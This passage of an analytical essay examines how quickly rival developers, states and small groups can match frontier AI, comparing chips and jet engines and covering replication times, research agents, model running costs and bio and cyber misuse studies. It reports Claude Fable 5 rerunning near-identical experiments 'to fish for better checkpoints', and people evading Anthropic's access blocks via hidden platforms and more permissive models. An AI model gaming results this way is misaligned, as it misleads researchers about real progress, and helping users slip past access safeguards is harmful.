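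China is closer with immersion DUV. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing these machines in July 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs, which a handful of new ones can't demonstrate. Low and colleagues expect Chinese machines capable of 7 nm production to be in large-scale use by the mid-2030s.

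ASML, meanwhile, keeps gaining experience that a team with one prototype cannot get, because its engineers learn from every machine that breaks down in a customer's factory. Fouquet said the company delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027.

Chinese companies have done better with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography machines, of which China makes five a year, compared with ASML's 130. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies now sell more etching and deposition tools than the American company KLA, though this is fairly weak evidence of success because KLA is best known for inspection equipment.

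### Jet engines

In a jet engine, burning gas drives a turbine, and the hotter the gas, the more power the engine gets from its fuel. In modern engines, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, which are also under enormous force because they spin so fast. The blades stay intact because cooler air flows through channels inside them, a ceramic coating insulates their surface, and each blade is made from a single crystal of metal.

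Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. To make a blade without these boundaries, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly draws the mould out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom lets only one crystal grow into the blade. Textbooks describe this process, and American airliners were flying with such blades in the early 1980s. But a foundry still has to find the temperatures, speeds and alloy mixture that produce good blades nearly every time, and a small flaw may show up only after long use.

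Testing is slow for the same reason. Airlines expect an engine to run for 10,000 hours or more between major overhauls, which would take nearly 14 months of continuous running. Harsher tests can shorten this, but they can't reproduce everything that happens in service. To certify an engine for airliners, American regulators require tests that include a 150-hour endurance run and proof that the casing will contain a blade that breaks off at full speed.

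China began developing the WS-10, an engine for fighter aircraft, in the late 1980s. It went into a Chinese copy of the Russian Su-27, where at one stage it reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with 400 for the original engine (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the source of that figure, also reports that China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. At China's main air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s, the country's most advanced fighters, flew with Russian engines. By the 2021 show, J-20s were flying with WS-10s.

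China began work on the more powerful WS-15 engine, intended for the J-20 fighter, in the 1990s. One exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause of the engine's problems. In 2023 a J-20 reportedly flew with two WS-15s, roughly three decades after work began.

Airliner engines have taken longer still. China began developing the CJ-1000A engine around 2010 to power its C919 passenger jet. The C919 entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a French-American company, and the CJ-1000A was still in testing in 2025. An air force with enough spares can put up with an engine that needs frequent overhauls, but an airline would lose money on it.

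### Does complexity protect the leader?

Gilli and Gilli, two scholars of international security, think engines are part of a general pattern. They argue that weapons have become so complex since the First World War that copying them is much harder than it used to be. They accept that before the war a rising country could catch up cheaply by copying, as political scientists had often assumed, because it avoided the leader's research costs and mistakes.

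A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of components that could interfere with each other grew even faster, because $n$ components form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. That is about 125,000 pairs for 500 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

According to Gilli and Gilli, this obstructs a copier in two ways. First, the copier needs laboratories, test facilities and experienced staff, which they call absorptive capacity, before it can use a stolen design. Second, much of the knowledge it needs is tacit and spread across thousands of people, so no single defector or set of files can supply it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, for example.

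The paper tests the argument on two rising powers, one of which is Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the head of its navy had held back research on the turbines such ships needed. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

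China set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data that included designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained a crashed American stealth plane and bought a great deal of Russian technology. Its J-20 fighter still took about twenty years to enter service, as long as the F-22 had taken, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22. A J-20 costs an estimated $100 million to $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22, so copying saved at most 30% per plane.

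The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the difference may come from the countries rather than the complexity of the weapons. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, and its excellent steel and chemical industries helped it build battleships. China in the late 1990s was poor and had only built fighters designed in the 1950s and 1960s. The evidence on the J-20 is also thin because China keeps the plane's performance secret. Gilli and Gilli rely partly on anonymous sources, and they infer from the plane's problems with engines and flight software that its electronics are poor.

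Sometimes a country trying to copy a technology has the skill but lacks a machine. Soviet spies obtained information on how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use it. Gilli and Gilli present this as a failure of absorptive capacity. However, the Soviet Union overcame the barrier in the early 1980s by illegally buying suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba.

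Gilli and Gilli claim only that China can't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it is bound to fail. Their article led to an exchange, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), in the same journal. The later history of Chinese engines supports both sides. The J-20 got Chinese engines within three years of the article, but by then China had been working on the WS-10 for more than thirty years.

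Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, argues that catching up is the wrong standard, because a country can be a dangerous rival without matching the leader. China quickly went from flying MiG-21s, a 1950s Soviet design, to building stealth fighters. Its conventional ballistic missile force has no equal, and only the United States controls more satellites. Gilli and Gilli could reply that missiles are comparatively simple, so China's success with them fits their theory. But this wouldn't answer Lind's main point that China can now make it very hard for American forces to operate in East Asia.

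The two sides are largely asking different questions. Gilli and Gilli ask whether a follower can match the best weapon of the day, while Lind asks whether it can reach a level good enough for its purposes. The same distinction applies to AI, where matching the frontier is different from reaching a fixed level of capability.

### Four features of a lasting lead

Chips and jet engines have four features in common that slow followers down. Feedback is slow and costly, physical processes vary from site to site, some lessons come only with volume, and the leader depends on a deep base of suppliers with skills of their own. Training a frontier model shares few of them:

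| Feature | Leading-edge chips | Jet engines | Training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, costly feedback | High | High | Low for experiments, medium for full runs |
| Physical processes that vary by site | High | High | Low |
| Learning that comes only with volume | High | High | Low to medium |
| Deep supplier base | High | High | Low, apart from chips |

An AI researcher can often test an idea on a small model within a day. A full training run is slow and expensive, but the developer can watch the model's error throughout and stop if something goes wrong. A chip engineer usually has to wait for the finished wafer to find out whether a change worked.

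Training code also behaves much the same in one data centre as in another. A new team has to learn to cope with breakdowns, but differences in local conditions, such as the water, don't force it to rediscover which settings produce a good model.

Volume matters somewhat more. A laboratory that has done many training runs knows more than one that has done few, and customers' use of a model can show where it fails. But serving another million people doesn't improve a developer's ability to train its next model the way making another million wafers improves a chipmaker's manufacturing. Volume doesn't always favour the established leader either. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so its companies gain the most experience.

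AI developers that trail the leaders can buy from many of the same data and training-environment suppliers, and much of the necessary software is free. A finished model, unlike a chip or a jet engine, can be copied perfectly.

But frontier AI depends on chips, which have all four features. So the most durable lead in AI may belong to the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines.

Even a long lead in chips turns into a much shorter one in AI. Suppose that a follower has to use chips eight years behind the best, and that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI found. The follower then gets $2^{8/1.7}$, or about 26 times, less computing for its money. If it otherwise matches the leader's budget and methods, and effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year as in the earlier worked example, its models trail by

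$$\frac{\ln 26}{\ln 14} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}.$$

An eight-year lag in chips thus means a lag of about 15 months in AI. This probably overstates the effect of older factories, since some of the gain in performance per dollar comes from better chip designs, which a follower can also work on. If the follower's chips stopped improving, its models would fall behind by roughly another two months each year.

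The calculation also assumes that the follower can buy as many chips as it can pay for, which isn't true of a country with too few lithography machines. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its companies can also rent or smuggle foreign chips. A chip shortage would limit how many large models China can train and how many people can use them, but it would do little to stop anyone from running a downloaded model on chips they already own.

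The lead in chips also separates countries more than companies. ASML sells its machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and any American AI developer with enough money can order chips made with them. ASML's long head start therefore protects Anthropic and OpenAI from some of their Chinese competitors, but not from each other or from a rich American newcomer.

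## How long the tacit brake lasts

Unwritten skill has helped leaders in chips and jet engines stay ahead for decades. In AI, followers catch up much sooner, and unwritten skill accounts for only part of the delay. Before releasing a model that matches the leader's, a follower has to learn that such a model is possible, work out how to build it, obtain compute, train it and decide to release it. Only the time spent working out how to build the model can count toward the tacit brake, and some of that time goes to rediscovering what the leader has written down but keeps secret.

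Some of these steps overlap. If a follower's researchers study the method while they wait for chips, the total delay is

$$T = a + \max(h, c) + r + p,$$

where $a$ is the time to learn that the thing is possible, $h$ the time to work out how, $c$ the wait for compute, $r$ the training run and $p$ the time before release. Suppose these take 1, 4, 6, 3 and 1 months. The total is 11 months, and it stays at 11 if the researchers learn twice as fast, because the chips still arrive after six. A follower that already has its chips would take nine months, and faster learning would cut that to seven. So a lack of skill costs most when the follower has everything else.

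The total time between a model and its copy can be misleading, as GPT-3 shows. Meta released its copy, OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI described the original. But Meta's project took only about 78 days to produce a trained model, and the paper followed about four months after training ended. In the roughly 16 months before the project began, Meta may have been practising on smaller models, waiting for chips or doing something else. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months but did not announce it for another year, so anyone counting from public announcements would have mistaken that year for a lack of skill.

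### Replication times

The table lists some well-known cases. The first four are history, from a time when frontier training was smaller and, in some respects, simpler.

| Breakthrough | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Meta's OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (late 2020) | RoseTTAFold (mid-2021) | About 7 months, with lower accuracy |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
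| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |
| Hacking skill of Mythos Preview (April 2026) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Under a month, slightly weaker |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2 months |

The rows measure different things, so they don't establish that the brake has shrunk from two years to two months. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 itself, and *OPT* (2022) calls the result comparable, though that may overstate its performance. Llama 3.1 405B was well past GPT-4 when it came out, so the 16-month gap overstates how long Meta needed to match GPT-4. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a composite test score, possibly with help from distillation.

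The choice of follower affects the trend just as much. If the first row used DeepMind instead of Meta, the series would start at seven months and most of the decline would disappear.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to be about as good as Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, if slightly worse. OpenAI could not have trained its model in the few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so this was hardly replication. The two companies must have reached that level more or less independently, and even complete secrecy about Mythos would not have prevented it.

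AlphaFold 2 and o1 are better evidence about skill, because in both cases the followers had enough compute. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the details, which DeepMind published on the same day as the academics' own paper. Epoch AI reports that they trained for four weeks on 64 chips and used perhaps half as much compute as DeepMind, so most of the seven months probably went on working out how to build the model. Even then, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Some of that ten-point gap must come from know-how that the academics still lacked.

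DeepSeek took four months from hearing about o1 to releasing R1, so working out the method took less than that. Epoch AI has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer. Still, these cases suggest that the brake on a new method lasts between a few weeks and six months for a skilled team with chips. They are much weaker evidence about inexperienced teams, which rarely get far enough to appear in such a table.

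### Papers, code and people

Detailed technical reports and logs, like those Meta published, help followers. Free training code helps more, because followers don't have to write as much themselves. OpenAI did not publish its training code for GPT-3, so researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere had to work out how to spread such a model over thousands of chips. They released the result, Megatron-LM, for free, and Meta and EleutherAI both built on it. Access to OpenAI's code would probably have saved Meta a couple of weeks and EleutherAI a couple of months. Inexperienced teams gain the most from such help, since a strong team could have written most of the material itself.

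Epoch AI points out that some researchers take their skills from OpenAI to poorer companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities for the leading laboratories, and the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Know-how also spreads more easily between nearby laboratories, which probably helps the rich ones clustered around San Francisco most. Job changes may therefore do more to keep the leaders level with one another than to help outsiders catch up.

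AI may also be able to write down skills that experts can't put into words themselves. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, tutoring conversations that included both a novice's and an expert's reply to a schoolchild's mistake. The model wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Groups of about 90 novices then read the model's steps, steps that researchers had drawn up from interviews with expert tutors, or nothing. Novices who read the model's steps came closer to the experts' standard than those who read the steps from the interviews.

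Correcting a child's arithmetic is very different from rescuing a training run. But a leading laboratory's computers can record most of its engineers' work, providing plenty of material for the same exercise. The laboratory would benefit at first, because a follower doesn't have the recordings. However, the resulting manual would be much easier to steal than the judgement of fifty engineers.

### Agents that supply the know-how

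AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could give a team know-how it would otherwise have to hire people for. The evidence comes from tests of how far agents get when given different amounts of information.

Li and colleagues, who rebuilt the 40 papers mentioned earlier, had their agents determine whether they could reuse code from a cited paper for each component of a method, could adapt that code, or had to write new code. The results were about 25% better than those of the best earlier system. Agents can evidently recover much of what a paper omits, though they would have less information to work from if they tried to reproduce a frontier laboratory's unpublished work.

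*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether publishing less would help. AI agents tried to rebuild three AI tools for biology using either the abstract or the full text of each tool's paper. They had the training data, one chip, 12 hours and no internet. For the simplest tool, the abstract was enough, and the full paper added nothing. For the tool of intermediate complexity, the full paper raised each of the four agents' average scores by five to nine percentage points. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool with either text.

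Withholding the details therefore mattered less than the complexity of the tool. The agents may have remembered some of the published code from training, which would make the abstract seem more sufficient than it was. They were also given the data, and data is among the things frontier developers guard most closely.

AI agents are worse at inventing a method than at reproducing one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each and asked for a new post-training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better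 by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

The second half of the experiment is more relevant to followers, who don't need to invent anything. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its results, and so did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method from memory. Even with the idea written out, the models lacked something the human researchers had, which is close to what "tacit knowledge" means.

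Some AI agents have much more tacit knowledge than others. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results, though none of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

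This kind of judgement may not need a huge model. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested agents on 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent had to recreate a missing graph by running the experiments behind it. A model with an estimated 5 trillion parameters got better results when directed by a 27-billion-parameter model trained for that role than it did alone. If that holds for frontier work, a follower could run the small trained model on modest hardware and rent access to the large one.

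Agents already do a good deal of the routine work inside the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, work for which a newcomer lacks experienced staff, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A company that rented the same agents would probably do worse, because OpenAI's agents can use its internal tools and records, and its researchers can tell when an answer is wrong.

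The leaders nonetheless pass on some of their skill with every model they sell. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. A customer who rents Sol gets a model with some of the skill needed to use OpenAI's data and training systems, though not the data or systems themselves. This is a new way for know-how to spread, since a nuclear programme that bought a machine still had to find somebody who could operate it.

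### Why the brake keeps coming back

Frontier work keeps requiring new skills. By the time followers could keep 1,000 chips running for two months, leaders were learning to manage tens of thousands, and then to build practice environments for agents that work for days. Leaders also publish less than they did, so each new skill takes longer to reach followers.

A simple calculation shows how the losses and gains balance. Suppose that each year the leaders' new work creates unwritten skill that would cost a follower $n$ months to acquire, and that followers pick up what they lack at a rate $\lambda$. The brake settles at

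$$S = \frac{n}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose $n$ is four months a year and followers acquire half of the missing skill every four months. Then $\lambda$ is about 2, and the brake settles at two months. Agents that help followers learn twice as fast would cut it to one month, but if the same agents also let the leaders create new skill twice as fast, it would return to two. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate.

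For a fixed capability, $n$ is zero because the leaders have moved on and the skill it requires no longer grows. At the same rate of learning, only an eighth of the original brake would remain after a year. Unwritten skill can therefore delay followers at the frontier indefinitely, but it gives any particular capability very little lasting protection.

Agents may also be slow to replace the skill that comes with practice. A test that Epoch AI released in July 2026, based on a complex board game, suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. Agents that repeat the same mistakes across training runs would be a poor substitute for people who have learned from earlier ones.

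### When AI research shortens the lag

Leaders have research agents before anyone else does, including models that they have not released. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, looked at Anthropic in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

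Whether this helps or hurts followers depends on how soon they get the same help. Suppose a follower trails by a lag $L$ and both sides are advancing at the same rate. Agents then multiply the leader's rate by $s$ at once, and the follower's by the same factor after a delay $d$. During the delay the leader pulls away, but afterwards the follower covers the distance at the new, faster rate. The lag settles at

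$$L' = \frac{L}{s} + d\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

With $s = 2$, the new lag is simply the average of the old lag and the delay. Take the follower from the earlier worked example, which has a tenth of the leader's compute and trails by ten months:

| When the follower gets comparable agents | Its lag |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 months |
| After 6 months | 8 months |
| After 10 months | 10 months |
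| Never | 17 months after two years, and rising |

AI-assisted research shortens the lag if followers get comparable agents in less time than the lag. A follower that can rent the leader's agents soon after the leader starts using them shortens its lag. One that has to build its own gets them one full lag later, so it stays the same number of months behind. If the leader keeps its best agents to itself and the follower can't build equivalents, the lag grows by six months a year.

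A follower's lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. In the six-month case, the lag falls from ten months to eight, but the gap in effective compute widens from 10-fold to nearly 40-fold because the leader advances further each month. A government that watched only the lag would think the follower was catching up.

The calculation also assumes that the follower can afford as many agents as the leader. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If agents double the leader's speed but raise a poorer follower's by only half, the lag grows by three months a year even when both use the same model. Because agents reduce the need for experienced people but increase the need for compute, they may help a rich newcomer such as Amazon far more than a small group of volunteers.

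It is unclear how large $s$ will become. Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that specialists at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far research could be automated. The leaders have more control over the delay $d$, since they decide when to sell an agent and to whom. Anthropic's short-lived attempt to make Fable 5 less useful to people building rival models was a way of lengthening the delay. Customers objected within days, but they might have less influence over a research agent that Anthropic never sold.

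## Great powers, firms and small groups

Research agents probably help a rich company more than a small group of volunteers, and most other advantages in AI are just as unevenly spread. The prediction that "many actors" will have frontier AI could mean that China will train models as good as America's, that banks will run such models on their own machines, or that terrorists will get help from one. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

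It also matters whether an actor can build a model, run a downloaded one or only rent access. The table lists two kinds of building separately. Advancing the frontier means making a better model than any that exists, and training to a past frontier level means training a model from scratch to match one that used to lead.

| Actor | Advance the frontier | Train to a past frontier level | Run and modify an open model | Buy access |
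|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | American companies do, for billions of dollars a year each; Chinese ones are months behind | Yes; Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek do so repeatedly | Yes, in thousands of copies | Yes, though Anthropic bars users in China |
| Other states | None at present | The richer ones, at older levels; a Swiss public consortium has trained a national model | Yes; two servers for Kimi K3 cost about $740,000 | Yes, while the supplier and its government allow it |
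| Large firms | Very few; Meta and Amazon have tried and still trail | Yes; Amazon's new team took 11 months | Yes | Yes |
| Start-ups and universities | Only a start-up with billions of dollars | Well-funded start-ups; universities at levels several years old | Yes; about $50,000 a month to rent servers for K3, or one chip for a small model | Yes |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | No | No known case | Yes; about $11,500 to rent servers for K3 for a week | Yes, with false identities or stolen keys, until the supplier notices |
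| Individuals | No | Perhaps GPT-3 (2020), for a few thousand dollars | Small models on a laptop | Yes; light use of K3 costs tens of dollars a month |

### What it costs to train

Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, reports that a single contract for computing power costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. That would come to $45 billion over three years, which is consistent with The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) description of a deal with SpaceX worth tens of billions. At $15 billion a year, the contract costs more than most countries spend on their armed forces, although some of the computing power goes to serving customers. It is therefore unsurprising that few countries build leading models. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant models developed in the United States in 2025, 35 in China, and one each in France and Britain.

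Matching an old model is far cheaper. According to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did. If a frontier run costs $500 million, GPT-4's cost about $50 million in early 2023. At the fourfold yearly fall used in earlier sections, matching GPT-4 in late 2026 would take

$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{4^{3.75}} \approx \$280{,}000$$

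of computing for the final run. An inexperienced team might need five times as much in total, to cover experiments and failed attempts, or about $1.4 million. The total could be lower if the team can skip experiments that the leaders have already run, as Epoch AI expects, or higher if it misses the efficiency gains that come only with scale. Either way, a good university could pay for it and most individuals could not.

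By the same arithmetic, the cost of training GPT-3 drops from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $600, or to $3,600 if costs fall only threefold a year.

Start-ups have very different budgets. Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters that the start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026. But a former OpenAI executive founded Thinking Machines, and it raised about $2 billion in its first large round of funding. Its success is therefore little evidence of what a few graduates renting cloud computing could do.

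### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the largest models that anyone can download, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If a model has $P$ parameters and each takes up $b$ bits, its weights fill

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8}$$

bytes. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in four bits each, which Hyperstack, a cloud company, works out at roughly 1.4 terabytes. The real files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), partly because some of the parameters take up more than four bits.

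K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many separate blocks of parameters that uses only a few at a time. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 blocks. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different blocks, so all of them have to stay loaded.

An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone need 12 of them. These chips come in servers of eight, so in practice K3 needs two servers. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with free software, gives a setup for two H200 servers and says that eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips are also enough. A company with many customers needs more. Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

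Featherless puts the price of two H200 servers at about $740,000, before electricity, cooling and an engineer's salary. Renting them costs about $50,000 a month at the median price of $4.29 per chip-hour, or $35,000 at the lowest price it found. Featherless sells access to K3, so it benefits if running the model yourself looks expensive. Its monthly figures also assume that the servers run all the time, which many users don't need. At the median price, one week costs

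$$16 \times 168 \times \$4.29 \approx \$11{,}500,$$

and one day costs about $1,650.

People have also compressed K3 to fit smaller machines. One version takes up 861 gigabytes and runs on a single H200 server for about $25,000 a month, but it is noticeably worse at long chains of reasoning. The smallest version has lost much of the model's ability, and at 466 gigabytes it would still fill 15 of the largest consumer graphics cards.

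Ordinary server memory is cheaper than the memory on these chips, but slower. K3 has to read about 52 gigabytes for each token it generates, so memory that delivers 576 gigabytes a second allows at most 11 tokens a second. A long task might require a million tokens, which would take more than a day. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes running K3 on second-hand servers with this kind of memory, which might suit a hobbyist who is willing to wait.

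A small model with 8 billion parameters, at four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits comfortably on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. If that memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the model can write up to 25 tokens a second, faster than K3 on the server memory just described. But it is much less capable. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

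Most people who want to use K3 can rent it. Access costs $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes, so someone who sends it 10 million tokens in a month and gets back 2 million pays $60. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same work would cost less than $5 a month after one year.

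Running your own copy of a model makes sense if you have an enormous amount of work for it or want to keep your prompts private. But privacy may not require your own servers, since Featherless promises not to log its customers' prompts.

### Which obstacle stops whom

Training a frontier model takes skills that aren't written down, which slows a government or company that wants to build its own. A group that downloads K3 only needs someone who can set up servers, and vLLM's guide lists the commands.

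The download does not include everything needed to reproduce K3, though. NVIDIA notes that Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training data or how it was collected. A criminal who only wants K3's help does not need this information, but a government that wants independence still relies on Moonshot or another developer for a better model.

A shortage of chips holds back Chinese companies most. Rich companies elsewhere can rent the chips they need because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute. That may change within a few years if those laboratories' use of compute keeps growing faster than the supply. A small group needs so few chips that a shortage would raise its costs but not stop it.

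Large firms can easily afford to run open models, but many find it inconvenient. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than the quality of the models. Poor tools slow down a bank with security rules and thousands of users much more than a hacker who needs only one working copy.

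Permission matters to anyone a supplier would refuse to serve, but people find ways around refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that used hidden routes to give life scientists access to Claude in countries the company does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. The platform also began using another company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. The blocks still had some effect. Anthropic's safeguards confined another researcher to two of its weakest models, which the company thinks provided mostly clerical help.

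### From advice to harm

Building an AI model and using one to do harm take different skills. A small group can download a model instead of building one, but it may still lack the skills to do harm with it.

How much it stops depends on the field. In hacking, the model can do most of the work. Anthropic describes lone operators and criminal gangs attacking many victims at once, in campaigns that it says would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. The attackers used Claude models less capable than Fable or Mythos. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service and chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common such attacks are.

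Physical work is harder to hand over to a model. A weapons cell in Yemen used Claude instead of software engineers to help write guidance software for a rocket. The rocket's test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the cell's members were asking Claude why.

The sharpest dispute is over whether AI now gives small groups enough of the laboratory skill they would need to use biological weapons. Many specialists used to be reassured that this skill is difficult to learn from written instructions. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed when it tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s.

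AI models seem to help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

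*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to complete a series of tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. Half had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters turned off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

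The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate with AI to more than a doubling. But people with AI tended to get further through the steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

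According to an article by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026), the outcome surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. The article also warns that the trial may understate what AI can do, because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. For instance, about 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide, advantages that a terrorist group would lack.

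In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged the idea that poor manual skill explained the result. They re-examined one task that began with a decision on paper. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as making the right choice, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded at the task. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

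The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and newer ones no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that a lack of practical skill will remain a barrier. Better advice doesn't remove the barrier, though, since more than half the people with a workable plan still failed, and those who chose one may have been more able to begin with.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separating basic laboratory technique, which they say people can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basics, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, because about 94% of its participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI. But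 they worked without a teacher, and a low success rate isn't reassuring if many people try.

The evidence suggests that AI did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It will probably help them more as its advice improves, but how much more is unknown.

Trained scientists in a state programme already have the practical skill that novices lack. Anthropic describes state-linked researchers using Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons, though it does not claim that they intended harm. One had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state.

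### Arguments that switch actors

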